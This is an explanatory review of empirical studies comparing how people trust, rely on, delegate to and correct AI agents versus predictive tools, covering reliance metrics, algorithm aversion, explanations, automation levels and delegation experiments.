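# How people trust, delegate to and correct AI agents, compared with predictive tools: the empirical evidence

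## What predictive tools and AI agents ask of the people who use them

Predictive tools and agents are both artificial intelligence (AI) systems, but they leave different work to the people who use them. A predictive tool gives a score, a classification or a recommendation for a single case, and a person decides what to do about it. Examples include software that marks suspicious areas on a medical scan and software that estimates whether a borrower will repay a loan. An AI agent takes a goal and pursues it through a series of actions, such as browsing websites, running code or sending messages. Researchers have no agreed definition of an agent, but *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives a workable one: an AI system with tools that allow it to take actions.

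Researchers ask much the same questions about predictive tools and AI agents: how far people trust them, how much people let them do, and whether people notice and fix their mistakes. But most research on trust in AI examines systems that recommend or inform, as *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) points out, and the standard measures come from that research. These measures are much better suited to studying people who receive advice and then decide than people who supervise an agent.

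### One trip, handled by two systems

Suppose a traveller has a morning flight from London to Amsterdam and a meeting there at 2 p.m. A predictive tool on her phone gives a 70% chance that the flight will leave more than an hour late. She can accept the prediction and look for another flight, or override it and go to the airport as planned. She may check the weather first. Her ticket doesn't change unless she acts. She has only one claim to judge, and by noon she can see on the departure board whether the flight was delayed that long.

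Now suppose she tells an agent to rebook the trip. She can first shape the outcome by stating her goal, which is to arrive by one o'clock, spend no more than £200 and keep the evening flight home. The agent has to fill in whatever she leaves out. Goals are also easy to state badly. In the experiment reported in *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), people used an agent for everyday tasks. One task was a request for flights from London to Amsterdam and back tomorrow, for a meeting next Wednesday. Unless tomorrow is Wednesday, somebody has to notice that those dates conflict.

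The agent may then show her a plan. Some versions of the experiment by He and colleagues let participants add, delete, rewrite or split steps of the plan before the agent acted. Some versions also let them check each tool call (a single action through a tool, such as a fare search or a payment) as it came up. They could press a button to proceed, type feedback and get a new proposal, or choose a different action and fill in its details themselves. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks by default for approval before it writes any file or runs any command. An auto-approve setting removes this checkpoint by letting an agent act without asking each time.

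She can also interrupt the agent if she sees it filling in a booking for the wrong airport, and give it a new instruction. Approval and interruption partly replace each other, because a person who checks every action beforehand seldom needs to interrupt. Anthropic also notes that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

Finally, she reviews the result. By then the agent may have cancelled the old ticket, paid for a new one and emailed her host to say that she will be late. She can still correct the work by changing what the agent has done or is about to do, but a refund may cost money and the email can't be unsent. Even if the email is accurate and polite, she may not have wanted anyone to send it, a problem that never arises with a delay forecast. Pochampally and colleagues write that users of agents in general have to judge both whether the output is right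 and whether the agent should have acted at all.

Delegation is when the traveller hands over the rebooking, and the choices it involves, before seeing the result. Oversight is everything the traveller does to keep the job on course, from setting a spending limit to checking the final result.

### The systems in between

Predictive tools and agents are the ends of a range. Engineers have graded automation for a long time: *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled work under the sea. For AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose five levels and name each after the role that remains for the user. Applied to the Amsterdam trip, the levels look roughly like this:

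| User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Suggests searches or summarises fare rules on request | Makes the plan and decides on every action |
| Collaborator | Drafts a plan and carries out its share of the work | Edits the plan, takes over at any time |
| Consultant | Plans and books, asking about preferences on the way | Gives feedback and requests changes, perhaps without any way to take over |
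| Approver | Works alone until it needs a password or a signature on a large payment | Approves or refuses |
| Observer | Does everything | Reads the log or switches the agent off |

The term "consultant" can mislead because it refers to either the person or the AI, depending on the scheme. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such schemes, also lists an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues on which the AI is the consultant.

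A predictive tool takes no action, so it sits just outside the operator end of the table. Code completion comes next. It proposes a few lines of a program, and the programmer accepts or rejects them, much as the traveller accepts or rejects a forecast. Unlike a forecast, the proposed lines are a piece of the finished work. A person using a chat assistant asks, reads, asks again and copies out whatever seems useful, so there may be no clear moment of acceptance. The assistant changes nothing outside the conversation until it is given a browser and a payment card, which make it an agent.

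A system's place on the range depends on its settings as well as its abilities. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, because even a very capable agent can be required to ask before each step. Claude Code, for example, can require the user's approval for everything or for nothing. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a middle setting, in which a separate classifier screens each tool call for destructive actions such as mass deletion of files. Two Claude Code users may therefore do quite different amounts of supervising.

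### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, a person's expectation of how well a system will perform, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is behaviour and refers to how much the person actually uses the system's output. Raees and Papangelis (2026) distinguish the two in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 papers, because either can occur without the other. For example, someone may doubt a system but have to use it anyway. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) add in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people also rely on systems to save time, reduce their workload or avoid risk.

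The traveller might doubt the delay forecast and still change her flight, because missing her meeting would be worse than buying a new ticket. She would then report low trust on a questionnaire, while the booking log would show that she relied on the forecast. Or she might trust the forecast but keep her flight because her employer does not pay for changes. Evidence about trust is therefore weak evidence about reliance, and vice versa. This matters for agents because much of the available evidence comes from either attitude surveys or behaviour logs.

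Reliance can go wrong in two directions. Over-reliance means accepting an output that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting one that is right. Researchers usually express both as shares:

over-reliance = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs

under-reliance = right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs

In a hypothetical example, a travel coordinator sees predictions for 100 flights, each marked "late" or "on time", and 80 of them are right. She rejects 8 of the 80 right predictions, so her under-reliance is 10%, and accepts 9 of the 20 wrong ones, so her over-reliance is 45%. Since there are only two possible answers, she is right whenever she rejects a wrong prediction. The 72 right predictions she accepts and the 11 wrong ones she rejects give her 83 right decisions, three more than the tool. She does better than the tool even though she accepts almost half of its errors, so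 a researcher could learn little from her overall accuracy about how she treats bad advice.

Some researchers define over-reliance more narrowly. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts it only where the person first gave the right answer and then changed it to match wrong advice. If the person and the tool agreed from the start, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the tool. Suppose the coordinator wrote down her own guesses first, and in 6 of the 20 wrong cases she had already made the same mistake as the tool. That leaves 14 cases of disagreement, and she switched to the wrong answer in 3 of them. Her over-reliance is then 3 ÷ 14, or 21%, about half the earlier figure for the same behaviour. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) also counts only cases of initial disagreement, with separate acceptance rates for correct and incorrect advice. Percentages from different studies may therefore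 not be comparable, because their denominators can include different cases.

For numerical estimates the usual measure is weight on advice, also called weight of advice. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) gives the formula in this form:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If the traveller first expects a delay of 20 minutes, the tool predicts 60, and she settles on 30, her weight on advice is (30 − 20) ÷ (60 − 20) = 0.25, because she moved a quarter of the way from her estimate to the tool's. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it fully. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports average weights of 0.38 and 0.41 for two AI advisers and 0.44 for a human expert in a forecasting experiment.

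The formula can produce meaningless weights when the first estimate and the advice are close together. For example, a first estimate of 58, advice of 60 and a final answer of 64 give a weight of 3. That forecasting experiment therefore left out cases with a gap of less than five units and cut off the remaining ratios at 0 and 1. Weight on advice also measures only influence. It doesn't take the true delay into account, so it can be high even when the advice is bad.

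### Why the measures do not carry over to agents

All of these measures assume that the person makes the final decision, and the better ones compare that decision with the person's first answer. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 papers they reviewed had people answer alone, see the advice, and then revise if they wished. A traveller who delegates the rebooking has no first answer, because working one out would mean doing the job herself. Researchers therefore can't calculate her weight on advice or apply the narrower definition of over-reliance.

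The unit of measurement is a further difficulty. Suppose the rebooking takes 50 steps, each step is right 99% of the time, errors occur independently, and the agent never recovers from one. The chance that the whole run is right is 0.99 multiplied by itself 50 times:

0.99^50 ≈ 0.605, or about 61%

The figure rises to 95% if each step is right 99.9% of the time, and falls to 8% if each step is right 95% of the time. Small differences in the quality of single steps, which a user could hardly notice, therefore make a large difference to the quality of the result.

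Over 100 such 50-step runs, the agent gets 1% of the steps wrong but about 39% of the runs. If the traveller rejects a run that contains one bad step, she has correctly refused a wrong output when errors are counted by run. When they are counted by step, she has refused one wrong output and 49 right ones, which looks like severe under-reliance. A delay forecast doesn't pose this problem because it is a single output.

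The 61% is only an illustration, because real agents depart from its assumptions. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) call this kind of calculation only a baseline, since an agent can recover from an error and one error can make the next more likely. In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) tested the independence assumption on 19 language models, which had to complete chains of up to 20 connected jobs in simulated web services. If the jobs were independent, the success rates on single jobs would imply that 41% of the 20-job chains succeed. The actual figure was 74%, after the researchers set aside two simulated environments in which no model completed the full chain. Part of the gap may come from the grading, because a chain did not have to pass every check that its parts faced separately. The researchers also suggest that a model that copes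 with the early jobs in an environment tends to cope with the later ones. Long chains were still less reliable than single jobs, where the models succeeded 93% of the time, but multiplying the single-job success rates overstated the decline.

Recovery from errors makes the biggest difference to how often an agent fails irreversibly. Wang and colleagues model an agent that has a 3% chance of making an error at each step, where an uncorrected error has a 5% chance at each step of becoming irreversible. With no recovery, about one run in ten avoids irreversible failure over 100 steps. If each step also brings a 25% chance of repairing the error, about six in ten do. The parameters are invented, but the example shows why oversight matters, since a person who catches errors in time is one source of repair.

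An agent's errors are hard to catch in time for someone who sees only the end product, because they can occur without any visible failure. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) examined agents that operate ordinary computer programs in workflows of more than 60 steps. Their errors of judgement stayed hidden for a median of 17 steps, and 60% surfaced only at the final step. Agents are also poor at noticing their own errors. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) identifies this as the main difficulty, because an agent that cannot detect its first error cannot recover from it.

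Failed runs often contain a warning. Wang and colleagues had an AI model annotate the full records of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The error that caused the failure typically occurred 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. An attentive person reading along could have noticed this evidence. The sample includes only failed runs, though, so it cannot show how often similar warnings appear in successful ones.

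An agent's final output can also look worse than the work behind it. In 169 of the 219 failed 20-job chains that Wan and colleagues analysed, the agent left the simulated services in the correct state but gave a wrong or incomplete answer. Nearly all of these 169 chains were in two environments. Similarly, the traveller might get the right ticket and a message with the wrong departure time. The formula doesn't cover outputs that are partly right, so it is unclear whether rejecting the whole job would count as under-reliance.

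Many of an agent's choices have no single right answer. For example, an agent may choose between a flight that is £40 cheaper and one that lands an hour earlier, and the traveller accepts its choice. Neither option is an error, so accepting it cannot count as over-reliance. A better term is deference, which means adopting a system's preferred option when more than one is defensible. Deference may matter a good deal over hundreds of small choices, and a measure that counts only errors will miss it.

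Researchers have found ways around parts of this. In a study by He and colleagues, participants said whether they trusted each plan to give a correct outcome. The researchers counted trust as well placed if participants trusted a plan that an expert had given top marks, or did not trust a plan with lower marks. To judge the execution, they wrote a reference sequence of actions. Even in a small simulation, they needed two standards of success, an exact match with the reference and a looser one that allowed harmless extra actions such as an unnecessary flight search. The method depends on tasks being simple enough for someone to write the answer in advance.

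Ibrahim and colleagues, writing about language models in general, propose judging reliance by its outcome when no answer key exists. They say a person over-relies if she relies on the system and does not get the result she wanted. This definition can be applied to open-ended work, but it also counts bad luck as bad judgement. If the traveller wants an error-free run from the 50-step agent, the definition would class about 39% of her delegations as over-reliance, even if she would have made more mistakes booking the flights herself.

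## Experiments and field studies of people using predictive advice

Most evidence on how people use predictive tools comes from experiments in which a participant answers a question alone, sees advice and answers again. Psychologists first used this method, called the judge-adviser design, to study how people take advice from each other, and later applied it to advice from software.

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, showed medical doctors a series of 30 patients, each described by age, gender and symptoms. A doctor chose one of four diagnoses, saw an AI system's diagnosis with a stated confidence such as 85%, and chose again. The screen then showed the correct diagnosis, and the doctor rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The AI was simulated, and the researchers set its probability of giving the correct answer. It was right in about 71% of cases, and the doctors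 were right in 74% without it.

The first answer, given before the advice, shows roughly what the person would have done without it, so researchers can attribute most changes to the advice. They can also vary one detail at random, such as the adviser's name, and measure how much that detail matters.

But asking people for an answer before they see the advice also changes how they behave. Someone who has already committed to a diagnosis can compare the advice with it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) tested this order as a remedy for over-reliance. Most software shows its prediction straight away, so the standard experiment may make people look more careful than they are at work. The experiment also needs cases with a known answer, and it is usually short. *AI as Teammate or Tool?* (Samu, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 works from 2023 to 2025 and found that most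 of the studies of interface design covered a single session.

### Avoiding algorithms and preferring them

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) cites an analysis of 136 studies in which simple statistical models outperformed human forecasters by 10% on average. The paper examines why people often choose the human forecast anyway.

In the first study, 361 people acted as admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done, using details such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made predictions from the same details. Before the main task, some participants saw 15 of the model's forecasts alongside the true results. Others made 15 forecasts themselves and saw how accurate they were, a third group saw both sets of results, and a control group saw neither. Everyone then made a single choice about whether the model's forecasts or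 their own would determine their pay for the next ten students.

People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, although it was more accurate than the human forecasters in all five of the team's studies. This also happened when the alternative was another participant's forecasts, and in a task about airline passengers where people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Across the studies, 741 people saw both the model's record and the human forecaster's, and 610 of them saw the model do better. Even those 610 tended to choose the model less often than people who had never seen it perform, though in one of the four studies that allowed this comparison the difference could have been due to chance.

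Participants' confidence ratings help explain this. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.0 out of 5 in the control group and 2.5 among people who had seen only the model's forecasts. Seeing their own larger errors did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

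In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people who had not yet seen an algorithm fail relied more on advice when it was attributed to the algorithm than when it was attributed to other people. Other researchers often cited the work described above as proof that people distrust algorithms in general. Logg, Minson and Moore asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, advised them that it was 163 pounds, and let them guess again. Some participants read that the figure came from an algorithm, and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged those guesses. Weight on advice, the share of the distance from their first guess to the advice that people moved, was 0.45 with the algorithm label and 0.30 with the human one.

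The label had a similar effect when people predicted the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and how attractive one stranger would find another (0.38 against 0.26). The team asked 119 academic researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment. On average, the researchers expected people to prefer the human advice.

These findings are compatible with those of Dietvorst and colleagues, because most of their participants were also willing to use the model before they saw it make mistakes. People's preference also depends on whose estimate the algorithm is compared with. When Logg and colleagues reused the airline task without showing anyone's past performance, 88% of participants preferred the algorithm's estimate to another participant's, but only 66% preferred it to their own. Some apparent aversion to algorithms therefore reflects people's high opinion of their own judgement.

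People can also prefer algorithmic advice to human advice and still use it too little. In a further experiment with 671 people, participants who received advice from an algorithm learned that it drew on 314 earlier guesses. One more guess adds almost nothing to an average of 314, so the most accurate response was to adopt the advice completely, a weight of 1. Participants gave it an average weight of 0.34. They gave advice from one randomly chosen person a weight of 0.24, where about 0.5 would have been best, so they underused the algorithm's advice by more than the person's.

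Logg and colleagues gave the same four estimation and forecasting tasks to 70 people who worked in US national security and 301 members of the public. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, so their forecasts were less accurate than those of members of the public who received the same advice from an algorithm.

People are much more willing to use an imperfect model if they can change its output. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) told 288 people that a model's predictions of school test results were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When the model's forecasts could not be changed, 32% of participants chose them over their own, compared with 76% when participants could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. Those who could adjust the forecasts also made smaller errors as a group, because more of them used the model.

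How far people could adjust a model hardly affected whether they chose it, as long as they could adjust it a little. In a second study, with 816 people, 47% chose a model they couldn't change, compared with 71% when they could adjust it by 10 percentiles, 71% for 5 and 68% for 2. Two percentiles is tiny for a model that is usually wrong by 17.5. People seem to want some say over the result, but not to mind how much. An approval button on an AI agent might similarly make people comfortable with the agent while giving them little real influence, but these experiments did not test that.

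The first of these studies also shows how strongly advice influences people who see it before forming a view. One group saw each of the model's forecasts and could then enter any number. Their forecasts differed from the model's by an average of 8.2 percentiles, compared with 18.7 for people who forecast without seeing the model's number.

### Using advice too little and too much

One person can show both algorithm aversion and over-reliance. The travel coordinator from the earlier example sees 100 predictions of whether a flight will be late or on time, and 80 of them are right. If she can't tell the right predictions from the wrong ones and accepts 70% of each, she rejects 24 of the 80 right predictions (30% under-reliance) and accepts 14 of the 20 wrong ones (70% over-reliance). She then makes 62 right decisions, 18 fewer than if she had accepted every prediction.

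Telling a user to trust the tool more would lead her to reject fewer correct predictions but accept more wrong ones. She needs a way to tell which predictions are wrong. For several years, researchers hoped that explanations of the predictions would provide one.

### Explanations and making people think first

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal and colleagues tested AI explanations under conditions that should have favoured them. Online workers judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, or answered 20 questions from a law school entrance test. The researchers chose cases where the AI and an unassisted person were about equally accurate, so each had a fair chance of catching the other's mistakes. In the review tasks, they paid an extra bonus for accuracy above 90%. Participants couldn't earn it just by copying the AI, which was right 84% of the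 time. Each condition had about 100 participants.

On the beer reviews, participants who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time, compared with 84% for the AI alone and 82% for people working alone. Participants who also saw an explanation, in which the software highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI, were right 88% of the time. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the three tasks, even when a person had written them.

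Explaining the AI's answer made people more likely to accept it whether it was right or wrong, so they did better on the cases where the AI was right and worse on those where it was wrong. These effects roughly cancelled out in the averages. Bansal and colleagues also tried showing the evidence for both answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. This made people less likely to agree with low-confidence predictions, but it did not significantly raise their accuracy either.

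Buçinca and colleagues tried to make people think before accepting an AI's answer. Participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a lower-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and was right about the main ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others first had to click a button, wait 30 seconds or make their own choice. The researchers analysed answers from 199 people.

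The table gives the results for finding the right ingredient to remove:

| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forced thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Making people think first reduced over-reliance, but they still followed almost half of the bad suggestions and did much worse on those meals than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy barely changed, which suggests that they lost some of their gain by rejecting good suggestions. For the complete answer, which included choosing the best replacement, the difference in over-reliance was too small to distinguish from chance.

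### Whether people with AI do better than either alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 to estimate how much the advice helped. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two averages by the spread of individual scores. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

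On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The second comparison is demanding, because an employer may not know in advance whether the person or the software is better at a task, and may have legal or ethical reasons, apart from accuracy, to keep a person involved.

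The result depended heavily on which was better to begin with. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One team in the sample ran the same experiment on different tasks and found both patterns:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
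| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when the AI gets it wrong. If so, human review is a weaker safeguard on tasks the AI does better than people, which are the tasks people have the most reason to hand over.

On average, explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference, but the type of task did. In tasks with a fixed set of options, combinations of people and AI did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). In open-ended tasks such as writing, the estimate was positive (g = 0.19), but it was based on only 34 results and the true effect could be zero. Results also varied enormously between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular tool.

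The sample provides little evidence about agents. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three of the experiments assigned separate parts of the job to the person and the AI in advance.

A newer reanalysis of the same 74 papers, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, gives more reason for hope. Most of the experiments gave participants little chance to learn in which cases the AI was reliable. In studies that told participants how their decisions had turned out, explanations were associated with better results than people or the AI could achieve alone. In studies that did not, explanations were associated with worse results. People may need to see outcomes before they can learn which explanations to believe.

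This compares studies that differed in many other ways, and the reanalysis calls for experiments that vary feedback directly. The study by Bansal and colleagues is a useful check because it gave people feedback after every case. People with explanations did better than both the AI and unassisted people, but people who had feedback without explanations did too. The explanations therefore did not account for the improvement in that study.

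### Advice in hospitals, child welfare and courts

Participants in laboratory studies often have only the information the model uses, as in the forecasting studies by Dietvorst and colleagues. Professionals may have additional information. For example, a judge can hear a defendant's lawyer, and a radiologist may know why a patient came in. Professionals' overrides are therefore more likely to improve on the tool's advice.

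Some of the best evidence that people can catch a tool's errors comes from a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there decide which reports to investigate, helped by a software score that estimates the risk to the child. For a time, a technical fault caused the system to miscalculate some scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff saw with the correct ones. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when an override required a supervisor's approval. They had also heard from the caller, which probably helped them notice when a score did not fit the case.

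Judges deciding on bail did less well. Their overrides are hard to assess, because if a judge keeps someone in jail, nobody finds out whether that person would have come back to court. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) developed statistical methods to account for these missing outcomes. They estimate that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than chance. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm, which an average across all the judges would have hidden.

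People may also override a tool's advice because they have a different goal. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied Virginia judges who received risk scores when sentencing people for serious crimes. The scores affected sentences, but judges were systematically lenient towards young defendants, whom the tool rated as high-risk. This leniency is under-reliance if the only aim is to prevent reoffending, but a judge could accept the score as accurate and still depart from it because they think young people deserve a second chance. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the scores reduced reoffending, and judges appeared to use them less over time.

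*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which radiologists read chest X-rays with or without an AI's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their diagnoses, but on average the AI's predictions did not. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own reading. They also treated its prediction as independent evidence, although both readings came from the same image and the same shadow could mislead both. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to either the radiologist or the AI than to have the radiologist use the AI's prediction.

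Like the national-security professionals in the laboratory, the radiologists and most of the judges relied too heavily on their own opinions. The hotline staff did better than the laboratory results suggest. This may be partly because they had information that the tool lacked, but that can't be the whole reason, since judges have such information too. The kind of error the tool makes may also matter. A fault in the calculation can produce a score that clearly doesn't fit the case, while an ordinary forecasting error gives no such sign.

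### Trust carried from one case to the next

Older experiments mostly compared averages between groups, while recent ones follow the same person from one decision to the next. In Srinivasan and Thomason's study, a simple rating of doctors' trust after one patient helped predict whether they would wrongly accept or wrongly reject the AI's advice on the next. When doctors initially disagreed with the AI and it was wrong, they switched to its diagnosis 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

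The researchers did not assign these levels of trust, so the doctors who trusted the AI more may have differed in other ways, such as skill. They also tested an AI that gave reasons for its answer when the user's trust was low and reasons against it when trust was high. Across the experiments with doctors and with members of the public, this reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38%. A forced pause when trust was high also reduced over-reliance, but a pause when trust was low did not reduce under-reliance.

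These results suggest that explanations may work better when they counter a person's current tendency to trust or distrust the advice than when everyone gets the same kind. This would be difficult in practice because the experiments asked people to rate their trust after every case, which few users would tolerate, and the researchers could not estimate trust accurately from behaviour alone.

People also carry their expectations from one task to another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used the same simulated AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images, and its accuracy differed between tasks. If someone's estimate of its accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their starting estimate for the next was 3 to 4 points higher. The researchers treat this as irrational, on the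 grounds that a rational user would start afresh with each task. That seems too strict, since a system that is good at one task may well be better at others. But a user who has only seen an assistant correct grammar still has little reason to expect good travel plans from it.

Within each task, people changed their estimates in the right direction but at about half the rate that probability theory recommends. Suppose someone begins with an estimate of 70%, and holds it as firmly as if they had already seen 7 right answers out of 10. They then see ten more answers, of which only 4 are right. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, the new estimate should be:

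(7 + 4) ÷ (10 + 10) = 55%

A person who updates at half the proper rate would still put the accuracy at 62.5%.

This slow updating seems to contradict algorithm aversion, in which people give up on a model soon after seeing it make mistakes. The results may differ because Biswas and colleagues measured estimates of accuracy, which can shift gradually, while Dietvorst and colleagues made people choose between a model and a person. Even a small loss of confidence could change that choice. In the Dietvorst studies, most people who were equally confident in the two chose the human forecasts.

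Slow learning may matter less if a tool stays the same for years, because users have time to catch up, but updates take that time away. Samu and colleagues describe long-term research with logistics planners, whose trust in a system grew as they became familiar with it and it reduced their workload. Frequent updates and inconsistent behaviour weakened that trust, even when the system still performed acceptably.

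Another recent experiment examined the reasons an adviser gives when there is no correct answer. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, used a questionnaire to measure the values of 121 people and then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday or prepare for a work presentation. Three AI advisers replied to each dilemma. The first recommended the option that the participant's values favoured and gave reasons based on those values. The second recommended the same option for reasons the participant cared less about. The third appealed to the participant's values but recommended the opposite option.

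When people chose which of the three advisers they would rather ask, they picked the last one 40% of the time, more often than either of the others. They may have wanted an adviser who understood them but could show them another side of the question. In most experiments, by contrast, the only sensible reason to listen to an adviser is to get the right answer. Agreement with an adviser's recommendation is therefore a poor measure of how much someone values the advice.

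Participants' preference for this adviser weakened when they imagined giving the advisers new tasks. They chose no adviser 12% of the time when the task was to consult one, and 38% of the time when the adviser would act on their behalf.

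## Studies that compare taking advice with handing over action

People in the experiment by Park and colleagues were warier of an adviser that would act for them than of one they would just consult, but they only imagined handing over a task. To learn what handing over changes, researchers need to observe people both taking a system's advice and letting it act, ideally on the same task. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI, Take the Wheel*, citing a review of 66 studies, that such designs are rare. The closest substitutes vary in how much the system does, and in some it never acts.

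### Degrees of automation

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment such as aircraft and control rooms, compared machines that advise with machines that act long before AI agents existed. They divide a job into four stages: gathering information, interpreting it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The degree of automation rises when a machine takes on a later stage or does more within a stage. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* illustrates this with alarms. An alarm that identifies the problem has a higher degree of automation than one that only signals that something is wrong, and an alarm that also advises on how to respond has a higher degree still.

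A 2014 meta-analysis in *Human Factors* covered 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Because the original papers seldom reported effect sizes, the analysts ranked the conditions within each experiment, once by degree of automation and once by result, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. Their measure, Kendall's tau, runs from −1 (opposite orders) to +1 (the same order).

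| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down and people took over by hand | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of what the system was doing | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation was associated with better results as long as the equipment worked, but with worse results when people suddenly had to do the job themselves. The analysts found no intermediate level of automation that gave the better results without the worse ones.

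The usual explanation is that automation puts people "out of the loop". Someone who chooses every action has to keep track of the situation. Once a machine does the choosing, that person can attend to other things, and has to work out what is going on when the machine fails. If this is right, performance after a failure should drop most when automation starts to choose actions. Six of the experiments compared automation that chooses actions with automation that does not, and the pattern was much stronger in these, at +0.68 for normal operation and −0.90 after a failure. However, the −0.90 comes from only two of the six, because the others did not measure performance after a failure. Direct evidence that people lose awareness of the situation is mixed. Of the 11 experiments that measured awareness, five found a loss, four found no effect and two found an improvement.

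A tool that recommends an action already does part of the choosing, even though a person still has to act, so the distinction between interpreting and choosing doesn't match the one between predictive tools and agents. These experiments therefore suggest that some of the downsides of delegation may begin when a system recommends an action, before it does anything itself.

Some of the machines carried out actions over time, in simulated tasks such as process control, but they were control systems with fixed functions, whereas an AI agent plans how to reach a goal stated in words. The meta-analysis also looked at complete breakdowns, which are hard to miss, while an agent can make an error and keep working as usual. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experiments of this kind can predict performance in any reasonably complex system, because they think complex technology differs in kind from simple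 technology. Their objection applies with some force to AI agents, which are less predictable than the equipment in the experiments.

### Choosing which cases to hand over

Out-of-the-loop research covers what happens after a machine has taken over, whereas Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, studied the decision to hand over. They asked 449 online workers to label 100 photographs, choosing from ten labels each time. Some workers could press a button to delegate a photograph to an image classifier. These workers knew the classifier's overall accuracy but never saw its answers, so unlike people who receive advice, they could not compare those answers with their own.

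The researchers also tested delegation from the classifier to people. The classifier estimated its chance of being right about each photograph. If that chance was at least as high as the workers' average accuracy, it classified the photograph itself. Otherwise, it passed the photograph to a person.

| Who did the labelling | Correct |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| Classifier alone | 77.0% |
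| People, who could delegate to the classifier | 74.0% |
| Classifier, which could delegate to people | 87.0% |

If every photograph had gone to whichever of the two, person or classifier, could label it correctly, accuracy would have been about 90%. The classifier came close to this by delegating some photographs to people. People gained so little from delegating to the classifier that the difference could be chance, and they would have been more accurate if they had handed over every photograph.

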